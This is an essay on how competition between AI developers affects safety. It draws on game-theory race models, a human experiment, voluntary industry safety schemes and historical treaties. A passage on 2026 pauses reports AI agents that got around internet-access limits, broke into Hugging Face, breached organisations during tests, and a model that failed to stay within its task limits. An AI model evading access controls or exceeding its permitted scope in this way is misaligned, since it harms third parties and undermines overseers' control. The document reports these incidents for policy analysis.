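If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the two most capable teams matters. Suppose the second team is 0.3 behind. To overtake the leader, it would have to set its safety level a little more than 0.3 lower than the leader's. It has no reason to do this if the leader's safety is at most 0.3/e, so the leader chooses that level. At e = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the risk is 40%. If the gap were only 0.1, the risk would be 80% even at e = 0.5.

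Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with µ = 1, gives the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that could be ahead or behind has no special reason to gamble, but a team does if it knows it is weak or can see a rival just behind it. At an enmity of 1, any knowledge of capabilities raises the risk by 17 percentage points. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk rises from zero to 56% when teams learn only their own capability.

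Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues see the most room for coordination in lowering it. Nations and teams could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. They could also agree to be safer than competition alone would allow. Merging would usually reduce the risk further by leaving fewer teams. With no information and an enmity of 0.5, two teams run no risk of disaster, but three run a 33% risk and five a 60% risk.

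The importance of skill also makes a large difference. If µ is 2 instead of 1, the risks for two teams at full enmity fall to 0%, 33% and 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI in which recklessness gains little, though they think the technology itself largely determines how much recklessness gains.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which nobody knows to be true. The case for ignorance also depends on rivals not knowing their own capabilities. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was roughly true, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers that sell working models and compare their test scores are no longer in that position. They can still hide things from each other,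 but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### When the stronger team can lose

Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly ahead can still lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuilt the race for two states with this in mind. In their version, a lead in performance (capability minus safety, as before) only improves a state's chance of winning. How much it does so depends on what they call decisiveness, m:

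chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. As m rises, the race approaches the Oxford model, in which the leader always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Dropping a safety test is hardly worth a greater risk of disaster if it improves a state's chances of winning only from 50% to 52%, but it is very tempting if it improves them to 99%.

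The effect of openness also depends on how decisive the race is. When states reveal their capabilities, some find that they are far apart. The laggard sees that it has little hope of catching up, and both can feel less pressure to race. Others find that they are neck and neck, and both cut their precautions to get in front. In highly decisive races with strong enmity, the second effect is larger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as it was in the Oxford model at high enmity. In less decisive races, private knowledge is more dangerous. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when m is about 6.

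Secrecy is dangerous in less decisive races because states that suspect they are behind take risks. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s partly because it greatly overestimated how many the Soviet Union had. This case and the others in the paper illustrate the theory but don't test it, because nobody can measure how decisive those races were.

A race is likely to be less decisive at an early stage, when nobody knows which research will pay off. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help "at least at the early, uncertain stages of development". They also warn readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs. If they're right, openness about capabilities is worth having early but could become harmful later. Rivals who sign a transparency agreement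 early might then need to disclose less as the race nears its end, even though suspicious governments would want more disclosure at that point.

Their other main finding is that when the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, each side benefits less from its own care, so both take less. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, a state chooses 45% less safety if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's than if only the winner's count, unless the race was so safe to begin with that the state was already taking more care than it needed to. An AI company can release something dangerous without winning the race, so this is a reason to apply a minimum safety standard to laggards too, even when they look too far behind to matter.

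### How close the rivals are in 2026

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States leads China by about six and a half months. The leading American companies are presumably closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals.

A six-week testing programme would use up about a fifth of the United States' six-and-a-half-month lead over China. If one American company is a month ahead of another, the same programme would use up its whole lead. On these figures, the United States could require thorough testing of its companies without falling behind China, but a single company might lose its lead if it alone tested thoroughly.

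Rivalry with China carries the added danger of greater enmity, because a government that comes second may fear for its country's safety, while a company loses only money and customers. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A laggard that can't bear to lose and can't win by careful work may decide to take more risks. The gap between the two countries is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

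It's harder to say how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest listening to the participants, since people who expect rapid and certain progress probably believe that a small lead will be enough to win. By that test, the race seems to have become much more decisive, given how Sacks and Trump talk about winning it and what employees at the leading companies expect from automated research.

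They could be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unjustified hype about quick progress can make a race more dangerous, and their example was the excitement over large language models. The experts they cited thought human-level AI was decades away. The example is less convincing now that language models have improved, but the warning still holds. Governments act on how decisive they think the race is, so a belief that the next six months will decide everything would tempt them to cut the same corners whether or not it was true.

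### What rivals should tell each other

Evidence of danger is the safest information to share. In the Oxford model, enmity measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a rival's success at 40 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 60/100, or 0.6. If it then learns that a disaster would be much worse than it thought, say −100, its enmity falls to 60/200, or 0.3, even though it likes its rival no better. With two teams whose capabilities are public, and µ at 1, this drop lowers the chance of disaster from 48% to 27%. A detailed account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face could have this effect on a rival while revealing fairly little about who is ahead, but it would have to leave out anything that helped others repeat the attack.

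Rivals also need to know whether the others are keeping their word. An outside evaluator can confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests and fixed any problems they found, without publishing how well the model writes software or designs chips. Rivals would still learn something, since even a notice that a model has entered testing reveals that it exists. But they would learn much less than they would from a full set of scores, and the confirmation would provide the trust that the earlier games required.

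News about who is ahead is much riskier. Brundage's proposal that companies give each other advance notice of major models could build trust, but companies would also learn when they were about to be overtaken. In the example of the two software models, the trouble began when one developer heard that its rival was nearly ready. Such news helps when a laggard wrongly believes it can still win or a leader wrongly believes a rival is close behind, but it does harm when two rivals discover that they are level.

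Nobody knows in advance which of these the news will be. Rivals might ask a trusted evaluator to compare their unreleased models and report the gap only if it was wide. But they would soon learn to infer from the evaluator's silence that the race was close.

It would be better to agree on the safety standard first and compare capabilities afterwards. Rivals who compare first lose the uncertainty that made fair terms acceptable, and if they find that they are level, they have no agreed minimum for their precautions. In the Oxford model, if a standard kept every team's safety at 0.9 or above, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, however close the teams were and whatever they knew about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model agreements, but they note that information may play a different role when agreements are possible, because states can then make their restraint depend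 on what they see the other side do.

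## Does rivalry make AI less safe, and can rules help without stopping progress?

In the Oxford model, an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster, so requiring every developer to take nearly all precautions greatly reduces the danger. But if skipping a precaution usually does no harm, the same rule mostly delays useful products. Whether a rule is worthwhile therefore depends on how risky it is to skip precautions and how much time skipping them saves.

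### When the careless win

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study these two quantities in a simple race between developers who either always take precautions or never do. The letters have new meanings here:

- W is the number of development steps it takes to win.
- c is what a careful developer pays for its precautions in each round. A careless one pays nothing.
- s is the speed of a careless developer. A careful one completes one step per round, and a careless one completes s steps, where s is greater than 1.
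- p_r is the chance that a careless developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

The first developer to finish wins a large prize, which developers share if they tie. Developers also earn a little each round from their existing products. They tend to copy whoever earns more, so the more profitable conduct spreads.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than c or the small earnings along the way. In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 10,000, W is 100 and s is 1.5. Two careful developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Two careless ones finish in two thirds of the time, which raises this to 75 per round, but only if they avoid a setback. A careless developer that races a careful one can take the whole prize, worth 150 per round, and leave its rival with almost nothing. Average earnings per round are then roughly as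 follows:

| Risk of a setback | Both careful | Both careless | Careless developer against a careful one | Which conduct spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 | Careless, and developers earn more that way |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 | Careless, though all would earn more if all were careful |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 | Careful, without any rules |

Developers as a group do better by being careful when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% in this example. But careful conduct spreads by itself only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the "dilemma zone", and they think safety rules are necessary only there in a short race. Above that range, fear of a setback is enough to keep developers careful. The range below it is the "innovation zone", where forcing everyone to be careful would leave developers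 worse off overall.

The dilemma zone contains two problems. When the risk is 60%, a developer earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so only penalties or rewards can change its mind. When the risk is 70%, being careless against a careful rival would earn it 45, less than the 50 it would get if both were careful. It then has good reason to be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 82% likely to be careful too. In the payoff conditions for cooperation, the first problem is a high gain from cheating and the second is a lack of trust. An agreement without penalties could help with the lack of trust but not with the gain from cheating.

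More rivals make the problem worse. With five developers instead of two, the dilemma zone extends from 33% up to 94%, because one careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. This is the model's clearest support for the claim that rivalry lowers safety. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) adds that the conflict shrinks when some developers have many more connections than others and so influence more of their peers.

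The threat of retaliation, which can sustain cooperation in repeated games, does little in a short race. Suppose a developer is careful in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. If the rival is careless from the start, it gains half a step in the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival stays half a step ahead and wins.

In a very long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize, so careful conduct can spread even in some cases where developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in those cases. The right policy therefore depends partly on how close the finish is, and a government that believes a decisive system is a year away will judge that differently from one that expects decades of gradual progress.

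### Who pays for a setback

Han and colleagues call an outcome better for society when the developers earn more on average. In the main model, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk. They also tried a version in which a setback destroys some or all of a careful rival's earnings, but this changed little in short races, because a careful developer that is losing the race has almost no earnings to destroy.

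Neither version includes harm to people outside the race. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as buyers.

Suppose, for illustration, that each setback also does 425 worth of damage to outsiders, on the same scale as the table. Carelessness is then better overall, counting outsiders, only if the risk is below 5%, instead of 33%. The developers don't bear this damage, so they behave as before, and careful conduct still spreads by itself only when the risk is above 78%. Rules are therefore needed when the risk is between 5% and 78%. The innovation zone may exist for a faulty photo app, but it could be very small for dangers that fall mostly on outsiders.

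Another assumption is that if the careless winner suffers a setback, its careful rival gets none of the prize. This may make carelessness look more attractive than it is, because in a real market, customers might well turn to the company whose product still worked.

### Punishing the wrong risks

Rivals can enforce safety themselves, for example by reporting a careless competitor to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) include developers who do this in their model of the race, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In the model, a developer that punishes a careless rival slows it down but also loses some of its own speed.

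Suppose the careless developer moves at 1.5 steps per round and the careful one at 1. If the careful developer punishes the careless one, slowing itself by 0.3 and its target by 1, their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5, and the careful developer is now faster. In the dilemma zone, this benefits everyone. But the punisher gains the same advantage when the risk of a setback is low, so careful conduct can spread even where risk-taking would have been more beneficial. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It becomes more likely when punishment slows the punisher less and the target more.

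In another version of the model, careful developers reward one another with help to go faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. This never drives out useful risk-taking, but in the dilemma zone it usually reduces carelessness less than punishment does, partly because developers can accept help without giving any and earn more than those who give it. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that sanctions suit technologies known early on to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medicines.

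A regulator would therefore like to know which zone it is in, but it usually can't know this early in a technology's life. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting two developers choose, before a race, whether to promise to be careful. If both promise and one breaks its word, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

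Developers who promise to take precautions protect themselves by taking them only with rivals who have made the same promise. If a rival refuses, they skip precautions too, so the rival can't win easily by refusing. In the simulations, most developers refuse and take risks when the danger is low. When it is moderate, the most common type makes the promise, keeps it and punishes rivals who don't. When the danger is high, developers are careful even without a promise. The results are similar whether rivals or an institution do the punishing, but if punishment is weak, some developers make the promise and break it.

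This supports early agreements that are voluntary to join but binding once joined. Such agreements don't require anyone to estimate the risk correctly in advance. But letting developers stay out is acceptable only because, in this model, they bear the risk themselves. If an untested AI system can cause a disaster for millions of people, its developer's honesty about not testing it does little to protect them. For such dangers, a minimum safety standard has to cover developers who would rather not join.

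### A race between strangers

These models assume that people copy whatever behaviour succeeds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a version of the race. They recruited 471 participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing one anonymous competitor.

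In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose SAFE and 2 if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

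Only a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules imply these average earnings over a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe |
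|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 to the unsafe player, 5 to the safe one |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 to the unsafe player, 5 to the safe one |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 to the unsafe player, 5 to the safe one |

At a maximum risk of 90%, a pair that always played safe would earn more than eight times as much as a pair that never did. Yet participants in that group chose UNSAFE 56% of the time from the second round on, the same rate as in the 60% group. The rate in the 10% group was 64%.

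Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference was close to zero (−0.03 standard deviations). They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict how often they chose UNSAFE, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing how the earlier participants behaved. That group took more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation.

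The clearest of the patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for afterwards is that people copied their rivals. In one of the main analyses, a participant's odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if a competitor had just chosen it. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means about a 70% chance of choosing UNSAFE.

The evidence for the finding in the title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen SAFE, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. In the analysis that adjusted for participants' first moves, a result at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time if there were no real effect (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the figure was about 11% (p = 0.113), too high for most researchers to accept. If the participant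 had just chosen UNSAFE, the estimated effect is reversed, with the player in front slightly more likely to choose it again. Earlier experiments on contests do suggest that people take more risks when they have little chance of winning, so laggards may well be more reckless, but this experiment is only modest evidence for that.

The experiment also can't show that rivalry makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would have required some participants to develop the technology alone. The experiment doesn't show what an agreement would have changed either, because participants had no way to make one.

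Companies and governments differ from these participants. A company has customers, lawyers and a reputation to protect, and several people usually have to approve a risky decision. It also faces stronger pressures than a £2 prize. Copying seems the result most likely to apply outside the experiment, because it doesn't depend on large stakes, and frontier developers have written similar behaviour into their safety policies by reserving the right to relax safeguards if others do. If it does apply, making careful conduct visible could help rivals reassure one another, but they could also copy a single visible lapse.

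### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

The American nuclear and chemical industries both began policing themselves through these schemes after disasters that frightened the public. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

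INPO's inspectors grade every plant and share the results with the heads of the other companies. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that the companies accepted this because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Shame among colleagues didn't always work, though. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant didn't improve enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After that, other companies had good reason to take INPO's complaints seriously.

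Responsible Care began as a set of codes that members promised to follow, without outside inspectors or real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. They found no sign that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Nobody stopped companies with poor records from joining and using the respectable label, and they may have had the most to gain from it.

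The comparison fits Han and colleagues' finding that promises attract cheats when punishment is weak. But the two industries also differed in how much their members competed. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they could tell each other how to run a reactor safely without losing customers, while chemical companies sold to the same buyers. INPO therefore shows that inspection backed by a regulator can raise safety, but not that it can do so among direct competitors.

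Frontier AI developers, like nuclear operators, are few and have reason to fear one another's accidents. They also compete for customers, much more fiercely than chemical companies do. They might accept inspectors as readily as nuclear operators did, but they would have far more to lose by sharing what they know.

### A pledge withdrawn

Some of the most direct evidence about rivalry came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

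This is close to what the race models predict for a developer with rivals just behind it. It's also better evidence than a general complaint about competition, because the company changed a specific rule and made the new one depend on its rivals. It doesn't show whether Anthropic then tested its models less thoroughly, or whether the company would have kept its old promise if that had required a great sacrifice.

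Askell and colleagues describe a company that responded to similar pressure by asking for rules. Microsoft worried that customers could use facial recognition to invade privacy or suppress political speech, but safeguards might have cost it more than they earned. In 2018 it called for regulation that would make every company invest in them. When rivals don't share its standard, a company that wants to be careful can lower that standard or try to have it imposed on everyone. Neither weakening a pledge nor asking for regulation proves whether a company cares about safety.

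### Pauses without a treaty

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without waiting for an international agreement:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and some riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
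| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools such as internet access | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced in September |

OpenAI describes its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused more broadly in September after an AI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal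 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions disprove the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI, a frontier developer, held back a finished or nearly finished product while its competitors were free to sell theirs.

But both companies acted after things had gone wrong. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The companies could expect lawsuits, investigations and angry customers after another breach. In Han and colleagues' terms, the risk to the developer itself had become large enough to make caution worthwhile without any agreement. This gives little reason to expect the same caution when the danger falls mainly on outsiders, or before a first accident too serious to learn from.

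The pauses were also mostly partial, and competition continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Some safety problems might take six months or more to fix, and a pause that long would be harder to accept than one of two weeks. We can't tell from these cases how long either company would wait while a rival pulled ahead.

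They also don't show that rivalry caused the incidents. A company with no competitors could still misconfigure a test or underestimate its own model. To find out, researchers would need to know what the companies had planned to do before release, which steps they cut and why. Companies rarely publish that, but outside evaluators with the same access as employees would be much better able to see it.

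### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord looks like a first step towards a minimum safety standard.

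The accord shows that rivals can agree on a common text soon after a shared scare. But signing it was less risky for them than accepting a binding rule, because nobody can enforce the accord in court. Many leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, so another set of signatures is weak evidence of a change in conduct.

In Han and colleagues' model of commitments, developers choose whether to promise, but those who promise and then cheat are penalized. The accord's signatories were free to stay out and face no legal penalty for breaking their word, so the accord is more like the early Responsible Care than INPO. An auditor could bring it closer to INPO if a regulator had the power to act on the auditor's findings. Like any purely American agreement, the accord also does not bind Chinese developers.

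The accord probably won't slow useful innovation much, because it doesn't limit what the companies may build. For the same reason, it's hard to say how much safety it adds. Its first real test will come when an auditor objects to a model its developer is in a hurry to release.

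## What early agreements did for other technologies

No AI agreement is old enough to show whether rivals will keep a common standard once doing so goes against their interests, but older technologies have longer records. Between 1944 and 1975, governments and scientists tried to agree on rules for airliners, atomic bombs, weapons in space, germ warfare and gene splicing. These attempts came at different stages of each technology's development, with different countries ahead, and compliance was far easier to check in some cases than in others.

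### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, eleven months after testing the first atomic bomb, the United States offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a rare case in which influential people seriously considered surrendering their country's monopoly on a new weapon. The offer was early in that nobody knew what nuclear technology would be able to do, though everyone knew the United States was ahead.

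Consultants to the State Department, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had drafted the original scheme. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If anyone else ran such a plant, that would be a warning in itself. The authority would spread its plants over many countries, so that each side would have a share if the system broke down. The consultants also planned to "denature" uranium, making it useless for weapons, before it went to national power stations, but this turned out to be impossible. People can easily make such mistakes when they write rules for a technology they barely understand.

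Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN, made it tougher. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto for the great powers. He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs only once the system of control was working.

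The Soviet Union, however, would have to open its resources to a survey as a first step. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, its uranium deposits and the secrecy of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with the United States giving up its main advantage first by destroying its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Under his plan, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

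Ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would never have given it up, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials didn't want to give up the bomb either. Two of the government's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A later war plan still assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in August 1949.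 Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined" because it faced so many obstacles.

An earlier opportunity came in 1944, before the bomb existed, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Roosevelt mainly reacted by suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have responded well. His spies were already telling him about the project, so the United States would have lost little by disclosing it, but the disclosure might not have impressed him much.

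1946 may also have been too early for an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly to lose, and the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to keep it permanently in second place.

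### The Chicago Convention, 1944

In November 1944, 54 states sent delegates to Chicago to write rules for civil aviation. The conference was early only in that nobody had yet divided up the postwar air routes. People had been flying aeroplanes for 41 years, and states already had an aviation convention from 1919. The United States was well ahead in transport aircraft, but Britain controlled many of the airfields where long flights had to refuel. *Peaceful Air Warfare* (Alan Dobson, 1991) describes their rivalry.

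Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main routes, an idea similar to Oppenheimer's later plan for uranium. The conference rejected it early on. Britain and Canada wanted an authority that could divide up routes and flights, while the United States wanted one that would only set technical rules and give advice. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the conference created, the hardest question was who could carry passengers between stops along a route. For example, an American airline flying from New York to Cairo through London would want to sell seats from London to Cairo, which would take customers from British airlines.

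The delegates couldn't find a formula for routes and fares, so the main convention has no articles on them. Separate agreements let each state decide which traffic rights to accept. By June 1947, 36 states had agreed to let one another's airlines fly over and refuel. At most 17 accepted the agreement granting the full set of rights, and the United States itself withdrew from it in July 1947. Pairs of governments negotiated most routes between themselves. The conference had much more success with technical rules, drafting 188 pages of them on subjects such as airworthiness and air traffic control. According to ICAO, these have since grown into more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, agreed among its member states, which now number 193.

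States can enforce these rules fairly easily because each controls its own airspace. Under Article 33 of the convention, a state must accept another state's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy, but only if that state's requirements meet the common minimum. An airline whose government lets standards slip can therefore lose access to foreign airports. Since the 1990s the American regulator has restricted flights by airlines from countries it thinks supervise them badly.

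Aircraft makers kept competing on range, comfort and running costs, and airlines competed on service. This was close to healthy competition, except that for decades airlines set international fares together through a trade association, with government approval. Ownership rules that date back to Chicago have also hindered mergers between airlines from different countries (Flying, *Commercial Aviation Turns 80*, 2024). Airlines thus had both a common safety standard and something like a cartel, a combination some critics fear from an AI pact.

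Aviation may have been an easy case. Crashes frighten customers, and two pilots approaching the same runway under different rules are both in danger, so neither gains by being the exception. The conference also took place without its most difficult potential member, the Soviet Union, which was invited but "did not show up", according to Kreindler's *Chicago Convention*, a law firm's account. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, so for 26 years the most successful of these agreements didn't include its leading member's main rival.

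### The Asilomar conference, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. A few American laboratories led the field, but there was no industry yet, and nobody knew how dangerous the work was. The Asilomar conference therefore took place when people still knew little about the technology, and before rules and commercial interests had settled.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join bacterial DNA to that of animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. The signers included several leading researchers in the field, whose own work would have to pause too. Berg later recalled that everyone had observed the pause.

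The voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of the pause with safety precautions. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the stronger the laboratory's physical barriers had to be, and riskier work also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. The attendees asked researchers to avoid a few experiments entirely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, after the feared accidents hadn't happened. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

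The NIH could withdraw grants from scientists who broke the guidelines, but companies followed them voluntarily. Rivalry put pressure on the rules almost immediately. In 1977 *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene, had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how Harvard researchers then took their work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in Britain, while the new company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals. Genentech won, so the guidelines gave an advantage to a different method but didn't stop the competition.

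Asilomar's success may owe more to its circumstances than to its rules. The scientists mostly knew one another and relied on the same few funders, and the danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and in *Molecular Politics* (1994) the historian Susan Wright argues that they narrowed a public question to a technical one that scientists could answer themselves. She also argues that commercial competition later helped to weaken the controls.

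### The Outer Space Treaty, 1967

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. Just over nine years later, the superpowers and many other states signed the Outer Space Treaty. Article IV forbids them to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It doesn't forbid missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, or conventional weapons in orbit.

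The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, when nobody knew which of them would reach the Moon first, so this case comes closest to an agreement made before anyone knows who will lead. But the treaty didn't limit the race to the Moon.

The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but gives states no right to inspect a satellite before launch. It does let them visit one another's bases on the Moon, though none existed when it was signed. The Soviet Union soon tested a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The United States decided not to call this a violation, partly because the missile did not complete an orbit, and the Soviet Union kept the system in service until 1983. There is no public evidence that any state has ever kept a nuclear weapon in orbit, although American officials warned in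 2024 that Russia was developing one.

The ban on bombs in orbit may have held mainly because nobody much wanted them. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to maintain, while a ground-based missile can reach another continent in about half an hour. The Kennedy administration had announced in 1962 that it had no plans for such weapons. Raymond Garthoff, then a State Department official, gives the background in *Banning the Bomb in Outer Space* (1980).

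The treaty removed one weapon from the rivalry but did not stop either side from rushing. On 27 January 1967, the day it opened for signature, three American astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal for the first Apollo flight. In April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz 1 capsule crashed. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) shows that Soviet managers had launched him even though earlier uncrewed test flights had gone badly.

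### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Armies had worked on such weapons for decades, so the treaty was early only in the sense that nobody yet knew what gene splicing would make possible. It covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972, because it bans agents "whatever their origin or method of production" unless a state can justify them for peaceful purposes.

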